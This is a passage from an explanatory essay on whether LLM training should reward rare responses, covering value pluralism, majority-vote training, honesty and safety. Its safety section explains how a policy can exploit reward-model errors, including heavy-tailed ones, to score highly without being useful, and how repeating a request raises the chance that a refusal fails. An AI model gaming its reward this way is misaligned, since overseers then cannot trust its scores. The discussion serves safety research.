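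People's choices varied widely within every country, but the models' English responses almost all leaned towards secular values and autonomy. The models matched the preferences of only 41% of people, counting a person as matched if their choices were at least as secular and as focused on autonomy as the lowest model score on each dimension. The bias was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models leaned the other way in Hindi.

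The researchers give the example of a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If a model never offers the religious reply, training can't reveal that anyone wants it. When the researchers sampled four responses from a model in the usual way, the set included at least one traditional response only 15% of the time on average. When they asked for four responses representing diverse values in a single request, the figure rose to 60%. Using this method with one model worked much better for learning people's differing preferences than sampling separately from all 21 models.

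These results add to the earlier case for showing raters more varied responses, but they don't support rewarding a response for being rare. Models rarely give religious replies, but many people want them, so a developer can justify giving them by pointing to that demand. The study measured what models write and doesn't show that users' values or ideas are becoming more alike.

The collective argument is still a good one when responses are equal in quality, because variety then leaves no individual user worse off. It is also the best reason so far to use rarity as a tie-breaker, though it supports rarity only as a means to variety. In the earlier example of 90% rivers and 10% glaciers, making the two equally common lowers the chance that two users get the same metaphor from 82% to 50%. Making ten metaphors equally common lowers it to 10%. Most of that drop comes from adding metaphors rather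 than from favouring the glacier.

Variety can also come from the users. If the model asks each person about the occasion for the speech, one might get a metaphor about a colleague's allotment and another a metaphor about a grandmother's clock. These would differ because the people differ, and would probably suit them better than a glacier metaphor chosen for its rarity.

### Does moral reasoning need varied responses?

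In *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether preserving variety helps a model reason about moral questions. They expected it to, because people with different values can defend different answers. They trained two small models on MoReBench, a set of moral problems with detailed scoring rubrics written by people. Some problems are everyday dilemmas, and others require reasoning within a particular ethical theory.

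Each rubric lists things that a response should or shouldn't do, with a weight for each. The reward is

(share of positive points earned) − (share of negative points incurred)

so it runs from −1 to 1. Scoring every response with GPT-5 would have cost too much, so the researchers trained a small model to imitate its judgements. The small judge agreed with GPT-5 87% of the time on the dilemmas and 69% on the theories.

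The table shows the average score of a single response for FlowRL and for four methods that maximise the reward. FlowRL instead tries to make each response's probability grow exponentially with its reward.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B, dilemmas | Qwen2.5-7B, theories | Llama 3.1 8B, dilemmas | Llama 3.1 8B, theories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| PPO | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
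| GRPO | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| REINFORCE++ | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| DAPO | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| FlowRL | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.72 |

Zhang, Liu and colleagues conclude that alignment doesn't necessarily require methods that preserve diversity. DAPO, the best reward-maximising method, beat FlowRL, which is designed to preserve diversity, in all four comparisons. But FlowRL beat PPO and GRPO in all four, and REINFORCE++ in three. DAPO also includes features meant to preserve variety during training, so its success is weak evidence that variety is unnecessary.

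The scoring couldn't have detected the main benefit that pluralists claim for variety, which is a wider choice of good responses. The researchers scored sets of eight responses as well as single ones, but a set's score was just the average of its eight scores. Eight copies of a response that scores 0.7 therefore get the same score as eight different responses that each score 0.7. FlowRL could have won only by producing better individual responses.

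The rubrics may also favour responses that cover every side, because they give points for considering the people affected, weighing trade-offs and making practical recommendations. They reward a response for including several views, but not for differing from other responses. An uncompromising defence of loyalty might score badly even if many people would find it the most helpful response.

The researchers' other explanation is that good moral answers really are alike. They took 500 high-scoring responses to each of several problems and plotted their embeddings on a two-dimensional map. In the six cases they show, solutions to mathematics problems formed several clusters, while responses to moral dilemmas mostly formed one. But the moral responses were scored with a rubric, so the single cluster may reflect what the rubric rewards. Two responses may also have similar embeddings because they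 discuss the same dilemma, even if they recommend different things.

In one dilemma printed in the paper, a fashion blogger gets an unreleased dress and the promise of career opportunities in return for a positive review, but finds the dress poorly made. The paper summarises six responses, two each from models trained with FlowRL, DAPO and REINFORCE++. All six list the considerations, compare the two options and recommend an honest but constructive review along with a private message to the brand. This may be good advice, since few moral views would support misleading the readers. But FlowRL's two responses are as alike as the others, so in this case FlowRL did not produce the variety whose value the experiment was meant to test.

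*Rethinking Diversity-Preserving RL for Pluralistic Alignment*, which appears to describe the same experiment, concludes more cautiously in its abstract that the results don't make diversity unimportant and that the need for it depends on what the evaluator rewards. A fairer test would recruit people with different values and count how many endorse at least one of the eight responses. Eight copies of a compromise could still win this test by satisfying more people than a varied set.

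Rewarding diversity has had modest effects on subjective questions. In *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025) first trained models on examples that reason through a question from the viewpoints of several people with a stake in it. They then trained the models further with GRPO, with or without a bonus for diversity in the reasoning. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the bonus raised accuracy on all six tests, by between 0.2 and 2.3 percentage points. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, it raised accuracy on four tests, two of them by 0.2 points or less, and lowered it by more than two points on the other two, one of which was about ethics.

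The bonus measured vocabulary, structure and organisation, all of which a model can vary without considering another point of view. The examples with several viewpoints did more, raising the Qwen model's accuracy on a test of ambiguous questions about social groups from 62% to 86% before any reinforcement learning. Wang, Fan and colleagues chose the viewpoints for their relevance to the question and their disagreement with each other, so a common view could qualify as easily as a rare one.

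## Honesty: when an unusual answer is a less likely one

Questions about values can have several good answers, but most factual questions have only one. There are hundreds of ways to get a date wrong, for example, so wrong answers tend to vary while right answers agree. Rarity is therefore evidence against a factual answer. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) reports a test in which researchers asked models the same short questions 100 times each. For every model, the more often it gave its most common answer, the more likely that answer was to be right. For OpenAI's o1-preview, the answer's frequency roughly matched its accuracy, so an answer it gave 70 times in 100 was right about 70% of the time.

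### Keeping the commonest answer

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, turned this pattern into a method. A model reasons through the same problem many times, and a program keeps the most common final answer. In one of their problems, Henry cycles 60 miles, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the question is how far he rode between the stops. The most probable solution from Google's PaLM-540B left out the last 15 miles and gave 40. Two sampled solutions reached the right answer, 25, through different reasoning.

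With 40 samples per problem, *self-consistency* raised PaLM's accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 56.5% to 74.4%. On a test of common sense, accuracy rose only from 79.0% to 80.7%. The method needs varied reasoning and worked less well when the researchers used a search procedure that produces more similar solutions. An unusual line of reasoning can therefore be valuable even when an unusual answer is suspect, because an answer deserves more trust if different lines of reasoning lead to it.

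### Training on the majority answer

The majority answer can also replace the answer key in training. In *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a model writes 64 responses to a problem, and training rewards responses that match the most common answer. This raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, from 12.9% to 40.2% on the AIME 2024 competition. The researchers trained and tested the model on the same problems, but the training did not use the correct answers.

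At the start, only 37% of the labels were right, but 92% of the rewards were. For example, suppose the right answer is 5, and ten responses give 3 twice, 5 once and seven other wrong numbers once each. The label is 3, which is wrong. The rewards for the two 3s and the 5 are therefore wrong, but the other seven wrong answers correctly get nothing, so seven of the ten rewards are right.

Despite the 92% figure, every response that training encourages in this example is wrong. The method also gets less useful information when only a few wrong answers are possible. On GPQA, a science test with four options per question, the same model's score fell from 29.1% to 27.7%, although five other models improved slightly.

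*Don't Peek at the Answer* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that rewarding a model for matching the majority of its own answers often helps at first, but then causes a collapse in which the model gives the same final answer to entirely different problems. The model still earns the full reward because its answers all agree. The paper's remedy scores each response by the share of samples that give the same answer, which is the opposite of a rarity bonus. But it stops training from directly adjusting the words of the final answer, so the model can raise its score only by changing its reasoning. Across nine tests, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 43.3% with this method, 41.4% with ordinary majority rewards and 43.9% with rewards based on the real answers.

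### When the majority is wrong

Suppose a question has two possible answers and each sample has a 60% chance of being right. The majority of 41 samples is then right about 90% of the time, and the majority of 201 samples about 99.8%. If each sample has only a 40% chance, the figures are 10% and 0.2%, so taking more samples makes the majority more likely to be wrong. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* that we can't tell from the samples which case applies. An answer that a model gives nearly every time can therefore look reliable even when it is false.

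Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Majority is not always right*, measured how often the most common answer is wrong when a less common one is right. On AIME 2025, a small Qwen model was right 35.7% of the time with one attempt, and the most common of eight answers was right 45.9% of the time. At least one of the eight was right 61.4% of the time, so in about 15% of cases the model had produced a right answer but a wrong one was more common. The researchers then trained a second model to read all eight solutions and write a final one, which raised accuracy to 50.0%. Training it only on cases where the majority was wrong raised its accuracy only slightly, from 44.9% to 46.1%, so it also needed examples where the majority was right.

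Asking several models instead of one doesn't always help, because models share mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. The best single model scored 90.5%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that accurate models share more of their errors than weak ones do. Popularity may explain some of this overlap, since *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) finds that when models err, they tend to pick the better-known option.

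Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, put a number on the problem. Among ten AI judges, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

If agreement is weaker evidence for the common answer than it seems, an uncommon answer is also less likely to be wrong than its rarity suggests. But rarity is still some evidence against an answer, and agreement between different models can be better evidence than one model's agreement with itself. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), a panel of models chose among twelve solutions from a single model. On all seven tests, the panel's choice was correct more often than that model's majority answer, by 0.5 to 20 percentage points.

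### EVOL-RL

Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Language Models without Labels*, tried to keep the benefits of both agreement and variety. Their method, EVOL-RL, uses the majority answer as TTRL does, but adds a reward for unusual reasoning. It compares embeddings of the reasoning and gives a higher novelty score to a response that is unlike the others. The reward then falls in one of two ranges:

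| Final answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| Matches the majority | 0.5 to 1, higher for more novel reasoning |
| Differs from the majority | −1 to −0.5, higher for more novel reasoning |

Because the ranges don't overlap, a minority answer always ranks below a majority one, however novel it is. Agreement comes first, and novelty is used only to break ties.

The next table shows how Qwen3-4B-Base performed on AIME 2025 after training on two other sets of problems. Besides its novelty reward, EVOL-RL has a reward for entropy and a rule that lets rare responses with high rewards gain probability faster. The third row keeps both but drops the novelty reward.

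| Training | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@16 | AIME 2024, pass@1 | AIME 2024, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5% | 30.0% | 5.5% | 30.0% |
| TTRL | 7.2% | 29.9% | 4.6% | 18.5% |
| EVOL-RL without novelty | 11.1% | 34.8% | 15.9% | 37.4% |
| EVOL-RL | 16.1% | 41.9% | 17.1% | 42.0% |

EVOL-RL clearly beats TTRL, but the novelty reward isn't always the main cause. It accounts for 5.0 of the 8.9 points gained in single-answer accuracy after training on MATH-500, but only 1.2 of the 12.5 points gained after training on AIME 2024.

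Zhou and colleagues also measured how often at least one response was right when the majority was wrong. Between two points in training, this share fell from 45.1% to 38.3% under TTRL and rose from 45.3% to 55.5% under EVOL-RL. The right minority answers still received lower rewards than the wrong majority ones. EVOL-RL only kept them available so that they could win a later vote.

The researchers prove that if the bonus for diversity is small enough, the best policy uses every correct method and never gives a wrong answer. The proof assumes that the reward identifies correct answers perfectly. If the reward makes mistakes, the bonus can do serious damage.

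### A rarity bonus for a date

Suppose someone asks when two countries signed a minor treaty. In 100 samples, a model gives the right date 70 times and ten different wrong dates three times each. A checker approves the right date and two of the wrong ones, perhaps because those two appear on an unreliable website. Of the 76 approved responses, 92% are right.

The table compares three rewards for approved responses. Rejected responses get no reward, and the last column shows roughly where the model would settle after long training with a small KL penalty.

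| Reward | Each right response | Each approved wrong response | Right answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval only | 1 | 1 | 92% |
| Approval × share of other samples that differ | 0.30 | 0.98 | 33% |
| Approval × inverse cluster size | 0.014 | 0.33 | 33% |

Without a rarity bonus, training removes the rejected dates and makes the model more accurate than before. With either bonus, the three approved dates end up equally common, so the model gives a wrong date two times out of three. If the checker had missed only one wrong date, the right date's share of answers would fall to 50%, and if it had missed all ten, to 9%. A strict tie-breaker has the same problem, because the three approved dates tie and it picks the rarest, which is wrong.

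A perfect checker would approve only the right date, so the bonus would have no effect. Once the model can produce the right answer to a question that has only one, a bonus for rare answers is therefore either useless or harmful. It may still help the model find that answer, as in the mathematics experiments described earlier. The bonus is safer for questions with many right answers. More than 60 people have won the Fields Medal, and if a checker approved 60 of them and two people who never won, a model that named all 62 equally often would still be right 97% of the time.

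The model in the treaty example was too varied to begin with. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) measures variety by the chance that two responses to the same prompt agree. For the treaty model, that chance is 0.7² + 10 × 0.03², or about 50%, whereas two responses from a perfectly informed model would always agree. The paper also uses a similar measure to compare computer programs written by four models with programs written by people, and finds some models less varied than people and others more varied. A developer who assumes that models are always too uniform may therefore add variety to a model that already has too much.

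### Asserting and offering

A novelist can move the treaty to another century without misleading anyone, because readers don't take a novel as a record of events. A historian can suggest an unusual date as a hypothesis, and a brainstorming partner can list ten explanations that are mostly wrong. All three *offer* something to enjoy or consider. Someone who *asserts* the date tells the reader that it is true, and the reader may repeat it in an essay or rely on it in an argument.

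Many responses both offer options and state facts. Dhingra gives the example of a user who asks how to manage severe chronic pain. A good response can offer a wide range of treatments, such as medicines and therapy, but its claims about drug interactions have to match the medical evidence. A bonus for the rarity of the whole response applies to both parts in the same way, so a model could earn it with an unusual treatment or an unusual dose.

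A model still has a duty to be accurate when it calls something a possibility. Listing a treatment implies that it is worth considering, so including a useless one misleads the user even if the model never says that it works. "The treaty may date from 1843" is a poor answer if the model has no more reason to mention 1843 than any other year.

Variety across users doesn't justify a false assertion either. The collective argument for variety worked because nobody lost anything by getting a different metaphor. But a user who gets the wrong date is worse off, even if others get the right one.

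A model that is unsure of the exact date can be honest by saying so or by making a broader claim, such as that the countries signed the treaty in the early 1840s. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025) shows that accuracy gradually rises as a model's claims become more general. The broader answer may also be less common than a bare date, but its merit is that the evidence supports it.

### Do more creative models make more mistakes?

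If training rewards unusual responses to creative requests, the habit might spread to questions of fact. *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs* (Glazer, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest test so far. The researchers disabled one internal component at a time in two small models, replacing its output with its average value. They identified the ten components in each model whose loss most reduced the creativity of its stories, then tested the model on trivia and search-engine questions with each of these disabled in turn. Disabling several of the ten raised factual accuracy far more than disabling randomly chosen components did.

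In a second experiment, the researchers recorded a model's internal activity while it wrote creative stories and plain ones, and used the difference to push the model towards or away from creativity. Pushing it towards creativity made its answers to trivia questions less accurate, and pushing it away made them more accurate. One explanation is that the creative prompts included an instruction to avoid the most obvious storyline, and the model carried this over to trivia, where the most obvious answer is usually right.

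Other evidence suggests that the trade-off between creativity and accuracy varies. *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?* (2025) compared several methods of reducing false statements and found that some increased the ability to produce varied ideas while others reduced it. If greater accuracy always reduced creativity, all of them should have reduced it. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) calls creativity and factual accuracy "fundamentally at odds", partly because a higher sampling temperature increases both novelty and error, but temperature makes every unlikely word more likely, whether good or bad.

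Deshpande, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards*, trained three models on Codenames, a game in which one player gives a single clue that links several words. The largest, with eight billion parameters, improved on eight of ten creativity tests and got slightly worse at reasoning. The two smaller ones became less creative and better at reasoning. Training rewarded clues that led to the right words, however common the clues were, so this shows only that training on a creative task doesn't have to reduce accuracy much.

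None of these experiments tested whether a model trained with a rarity bonus overstates its confidence or makes claims its own evidence doesn't support. Soft Preference Learning reduced overconfidence, but that doesn't answer this question, because a model can spread its probability more evenly across answers and still state each one without expressing doubt.

A direct test would be to train two copies of a model on the same open-ended requests, one with a rarity bonus and one without, and then ask both the same factual questions. Researchers would record each copy's accuracy and stated confidence, and have it rate how likely several possible answers were to be true. Suppose the copy trained without the bonus correctly answered 1841, and the copy trained with it answered 1843. If the second copy still rated 1841 as more likely, it would be stating something its own assessment didn't support.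 If it rated 1843 highest, the training would have damaged its knowledge or judgement instead.

### False balance

A model can mislead people about the evidence without saying anything false. Large studies have found no link between the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine and autism. Suppose 1,000 parents ask whether the vaccine causes autism. If a bonus for rarity makes the model say yes 10% of the time, it misinforms 100 of them. If every response instead gives half its space to each side, all 1,000 may conclude that scientists are evenly divided. This is *false balance*, giving a claim more room than the evidence warrants.

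A user's values can make an uncommon answer right for that user, but they don't change how dangerous a vaccine is. An Overton pluralistic response, which covers every reasonable view, therefore needs a different test for facts than for values. Wide support may be enough to include a moral view, but a factual claim needs evidence no matter how many people believe it.

A response can still discuss a fringe claim. A parent who has heard the claim about autism will probably want to know where it came from and why researchers rejected it. Every response to that question should say plainly that the evidence is against the claim, even though this makes the responses less diverse.

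### When the rare answer is true

An obvious reply is that some rare answers are true but neglected, and training on the majority will make them rarer still. Models do contain such answers. *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (2024) reports that on one set of factual questions, Llama 3 8B's most probable answer was right only 17.2% of the time, but the right answer was among its five most probable 57.9% of the time. *Inside-Out* (2025) describes a more extreme case, in which a model never gave the right answer in 1,000 attempts but ranked it above every wrong one when asked to assess the candidates.

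These findings are a good reason to consider answers other than the most common one, but not to prefer the rarest. If only one of the top five answers is right, the other four are wrong. *Inside-Out* identified the right answer using the model's assessment, not the answer's rarity.

Economists and psychologists have studied a similar problem in crowds of people. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) uses the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes because it is the state's best-known city, but the capital is Harrisburg. Under the *surprisingly popular* rule, people give their own answer and predict how others will answer, and the answer that gets more votes than predicted wins.

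Suppose 60% say yes and expect 90% of people to agree with them. The other 40% know about Harrisburg but predict that 80% will say yes. The average prediction is then 86% for yes and 14% for no. Since 40% said no, more than the predicted 14%, the rule picks no, which is the right answer. The rule favors an answer only when it is more common than predicted, so a date that 3% of people give has no advantage if the average prediction for it was also 3%. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) reports that a related method could also find the right answer to a single question that most people got wrong.

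The rule may not work as well for language models. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) finds that it does worse with them than a simple majority vote and proposes a modified version. The rule relies on informed people knowing which mistake others will make, and models that share the same mistake may include no informed minority.

Better evidence usually comes from outside the samples. If a model gives 1841 as the date of a treaty 97 times and 1843 three times, a scan of the signed document would show which date is right. Without one, a researcher could check whether the sources for 1841 are independent or all copied the same encyclopedia. The researcher could also look into how the common date arose. If the countries agreed on terms in 1841 but didn't sign until 1843, that would explain why the model usually gives 1841, and 1843 would be less likely to be a random error. If nobody can find a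 source for 1843 and the model gives a different reason for it each time, 1843 is probably a mistake.

If the evidence favours 1843, the model should give that date to everyone who asks, and training should keep rewarding it after it has become the usual answer. A rarity bonus would instead shrink for the right date as it became more common and grow for any wrong dates that remained.

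## Safety: why rare responses carry more risk

A rare answer to a factual question is usually wrong, and a rare response to a harmful request is often dangerous. For example, a well-trained model nearly always refuses to write malware, so the rare response is the one that complies. Dhingra treats sameness as a merit where safety is concerned, because a model should keep refusing when a user rephrases the request, translates it or presents it as role-play. It should also keep refusing when the user repeats the request. If a model refuses 99 times out of 100, a user who sends the same request 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful response.

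Suppose a model answers a harmful request with seven refusals and one set of working instructions. A rarity bonus would favour the instructions unless a reward model or safety filter caught them first, so the safety of the bonus depends on how well these checks work on unusual text.

### Why checks fail on unusual text

Most of the comparisons that a reward model learns from involve common kinds of response. If raters judge 20,000 responses, a kind that the model writes once in 100,000 times has only an 18% chance of appearing even once. The reward model will probably have to score it by its resemblance to other text. A safety filter trained on examples has the same problem.

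The resulting errors can make a score too low or too high. Dhingra cites research by Mire and colleagues, who found that reward models penalise African American English, so harmless text can lose points for being in a less common dialect. That is unfair to the people who write that way. But training pushes a model towards high-scoring responses, so the model learns to exploit the opposite error, a high score for a harmful response.

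*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) says the main purpose of the KL penalty is to limit the reward model's errors by keeping the policy near the text that the reward model was trained on. It cites experiments by Gao and colleagues in which a model's true performance began to fall once training had moved it too far from its starting point, a problem known as *reward over-optimization*. A bonus for responses that are rare under the reference model pushes the policy away from that starting point, towards the kind of text that the reward model was trained on little of.

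### What a filter leaves behind

A filter that works equally well on common and rare responses still leaves the rare ones more dangerous. In the following invented example, 0.1% of common responses and 2% of rare ones are unsafe. The filter removes 90% of unsafe responses and lets every safe one through.

| | Common | Rare |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Unsafe before filtering | 100 | 2,000 |
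| Unsafe after filtering | 10 | 200 |
| All responses that pass | 99,910 | 98,200 |
| Unsafe share of those that pass | 0.010% | 0.204% |

The filter makes both groups about ten times safer, but a rare response that passes is still about 20 times as likely to be unsafe as a common one. The filter would have to remove 99.5% of unsafe rare responses to make the rare responses that pass as safe as the common ones. If it does worse on unusual text and removes only 70%, the ratio rises to about 60.

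A rarity bonus also increases the number of rare responses. If rare responses make up 5% of a million responses, 195 unsafe responses get past the filter. If a bonus raises that share to 50%, 1,050 get past the same filter, so users would see more than five times as many unsafe responses.

The real rates depend heavily on the prompt. A ratio of 20 matters a great deal for questions about medicines or explosives, but hardly at all for metaphors about time, where both rates are practically zero.

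### Rare responses with very high scores

The size of a reward model's errors matters as well as their number. Kwa and colleagues treat a response's score as its true usefulness plus an error. They prove that if the errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that enormous errors are rare but not vanishingly so, a policy can reach an extremely high average score without becoming more useful, even while staying very close to the reference model.

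Suppose scores average zero, and a policy could raise its average to 10 by sometimes writing a worthless response with an inflated score. The higher that score, the less often the policy needs to write the response. In the heavy-tailed column of the table, the reference model writes a response with a mistaken score of s with probability 1/s³. In the light-tailed column, the probability is e^−s, which shrinks much faster as s grows.

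| Mistaken score | How often the policy must write it | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.002 | 10.0 |

With a light tail, the policy always has to move far from the reference model to gain those 10 points, but with a heavy tail, the larger the error it exploits, the less it has to move. Because KL divergence is an average, a response that the policy writes once in 10,000 times adds very little to it, even if training has made that response 100 billion times more likely than before.

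Raising the quality threshold doesn't always solve this problem. Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are independent of usefulness and have a much heavier tail, responses that pass an extremely high threshold are on average no more useful than unselected ones, because they pass when large errors raise their scores. If the errors are independent and sufficiently light-tailed, a higher threshold does select more useful responses.

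The evidence on actual reward models is fairly reassuring. Kwa and colleagues examined two open ones, and the scores of ordinary text looked light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences that one of them, Starling 7B-alpha, would overrate. A policy that used the best sequence 1% of the time would have gained only 0.02 to 0.03 points, at a KL divergence of more than 13. However, the results were ambiguous when they tested Starling on 30,000 sequences of random tokens, which are about as unusual as text can be. Both models are also now old. Developers can rule out the extreme failure by capping the reward, although a harmful response could still reach the cap.

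In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a different penalty, based on Rényi divergence, a family of measures that can give more weight to large increases in a response's probability. At the extreme, only the largest increase counts. They trained a small Qwen model on scores they had made heavy-tailed, for instance by raising each one to the eighth power and keeping its sign, and checked the results with a stronger reward model. Under the KL penalty, training was unstable, and a higher training score did not reliably mean a higher score from the stronger model. Under the stricter Rényi penalties, the two scores tracked each other more closely. Zhang and colleagues stress that they created the heavy tails themselves, because widely used reward models look light-tailed on the kinds of prompt they were trained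 for. That observation is weaker evidence about the unusual text that a rarity bonus would bring in.

Some rewards for rarity remove the KL penalty's protection. The method of GX-Chen and colleagues, described earlier, makes every response above a quality threshold equally likely, however rare it was in the reference model. Suppose 1,000 good responses pass the threshold, along with 1,000 harmful ones that the reward model overrates but scores no higher than the good ones. If the reference model produced one of the harmful responses only once in a million times, ordinary training would leave them about that rare. Under the equalising method, perfect training would make half of all responses harmful. Real training might never sample the harmful responses and so never reinforce them, but a developer could not rely on that.

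### Being ordinary as a reason in a response's favour

These problems suggest instead that being ordinary can count in favour of a response. The blog post *when to use quantilization* gives the intuition. People who write down a goal may forget to mention some possible failures, but they should at least remember the mistakes they often make themselves. If people do something all the time and nobody objects, it is probably acceptable.

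That a response is common is only evidence that it is safe, just as rarity was only evidence of error on factual questions. A widespread habit may do harm that nobody has noticed, and a flaw in a model's most common response reaches the most users. The case of African American English shows that what is unusual in a model's training data may be ordinary among people.

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), turned the principle into a rule for choosing actions. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, a *quantilizer* starts from a trusted distribution, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. It ranks the actions by how good they seem and picks at random from the top fraction, q. With q at 0.1, it picks from the top 10%. This gives a simple limit:

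probability of an action ≤ (its probability under the trusted distribution) / q

A 0.1-quantilizer can therefore make an action at most ten times as likely as it is under the trusted distribution. Its expected harm is also at most ten times that of the trusted distribution, for any kind of harm, including kinds no one anticipated. If actions drawn from the trusted distribution cause serious harm once in 100,000 times, the quantilizer's actions do so at most once in 10,000. Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same limit on harm achieves a higher expected score.

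The KL penalty gives no such guarantee. Suppose someone asks how to get rid of a wasp nest, and a reward model badly overrates the advice to burn it with petrol. The table compares a 0.1-quantilizer with the best policy under a KL penalty.

| Advice | Trusted probability | Score | Quantilizer | KL penalty, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call a pest controller | 60% | 7 | 0% | under 0.001% |
| Spray the nest at dusk | 30% | 7.5 | 0% | under 0.001% |
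| Leave it until winter | 9.9% | 8 | 99% | under 0.001% |
| Burn it out with petrol | 0.1% | 10 | 1% | over 99.999% |

The KL penalty for always recommending petrol is only 0.69 points, while petrol scores 2 points higher than the next best advice. With β at 1, the policy would recommend petrol about 1.5% of the time, but only because the reward model's error is fairly small. If the reward model had scored petrol at 20, the policy would recommend it 99.7% of the time. The quantilizer's rate stays at 1% however large the error is.

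The quantilizer in this example nearly always gives advice that was uncommon before. It limits how quickly a response can go from rare to common without ruling out rare responses. Sampling sets a similar limit. If a developer draws 16 responses from a trusted model and picks one by any rule, even one that chooses the rarest response that passes a quality check, no response can become more than 16 times as likely, because it first has to turn up among the 16. Zhang and colleagues show that picking the highest-scoring of several samples also avoids the worst effects of heavy-tailed errors. But if the developer trains the model to imitate the chosen responses and does this for three rounds, the limit rises to 16³, or 4,096.

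According to Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, quantilization works when the trusted distribution does reasonably well on whatever the score leaves out and the score errs mainly by overrating actions. If the score instead overlooks large benefits, either copying the trusted distribution or maximising the score has a better guarantee than quantilization.

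Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading scores. One was a pinball game in which a program can gain points forever by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Quantilizers beat systems trained to maximise the score on all three tasks. But they clearly beat imitation of people on only one, and did somewhat worse on the other two, including pinball, the only task for which the theory gave a guarantee. Staying close to human behaviour seems to have helped more than selecting the highest-scoring examples of it.

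MIRI also notes that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. A related problem arises if a language model applies the rule to each token separately. With q at 0.5, each token can become at most twice as likely, but a sequence of ten tokens can become up to 1,024 times as likely. The limit therefore has to apply to whole responses.

### ReDiPO: taking unusual answers from the base model

A quantilizer is only as safe as its trusted distribution, and a base model would be a poor choice. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, three base models that Samuel, Chang and Iyyer (2026), in *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment*, tested gave a harmful answer between 41% and 55% of the time. Samuel and colleagues tried to recover the base models' greater variety without the harm. Their method, ReDiPO, builds preference pairs in five steps:

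1. The base model and the chat model each write 16 responses to a prompt. The chat model then rewrites the base model's responses in its own style, keeping their content.
2. A separate language model, GPT-5.4 nano, labels each response as safe or unsafe, and the method discards the unsafe ones.
3. A reward model scores the rest. The method discards any response that scores less than 85% of the chat model's average for that prompt, then drops prompts with too few responses left.
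4. The method pairs responses whose scores differ by no more than six points. In each pair, the chosen response is the less redundant one, by the nearest-neighbour measure described earlier.
5. It keeps the quarter of pairs with the largest difference in redundancy and trains the chat model on them with ordinary DPO.

The prompts asked for ideas, creative writing or answers to open questions. Both responses in a pair have already passed the same checks, so an unusual response wins only if it is less redundant than the other, which is supposedly of similar quality.

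The first table shows the number of distinct answers in ten on NoveltyBench, the test of variety described in the first section.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | OLMo-3-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 8.78 | 8.17 | 8.79 |
| Original chat model | 2.56 | 5.57 | 5.16 |
| DPO on quality alone | 2.56 | 5.17 | 3.67 |
| DivPO | 2.57 | 5.23 | 4.97 |
| ReDiPO | 6.00 | 7.43 | 7.42 |

ReDiPO increased variety by 134%, 33% and 44%, while DivPO had almost no effect. The original Llama chat model answered "boxing" eight times out of ten when asked to name a combat sport. After ReDiPO, its answers also included wrestling, judo, karate and Brazilian jiu-jitsu.

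The second table shows how often each model gave a harmful answer on HarmBench, which researchers call the *attack success rate*.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | OLMo-3-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 41.3% | 55.4% | 52.5% |
| Original chat model | 4.2% | 10.4% | 22.5% |
| DPO on quality alone | 6.3% | 9.2% | 36.7% |
| DivPO | 5.0% | 9.2% | 25.0% |
| ReDiPO | 2.9% | 8.3% | 19.2% |

Attack success fell slightly on all three models, but by less than the margins of error, which are about two to five points. The results are good evidence against a large loss of safety but only weak evidence of a gain. The largest rise in attack success came from DPO on quality alone, which does not reward variety and made Llama much less safe. The models mostly kept their general ability, though Llama's score on a test of following exact instructions fell from 74.3% to 68.4%.

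### Which parts of ReDiPO matter

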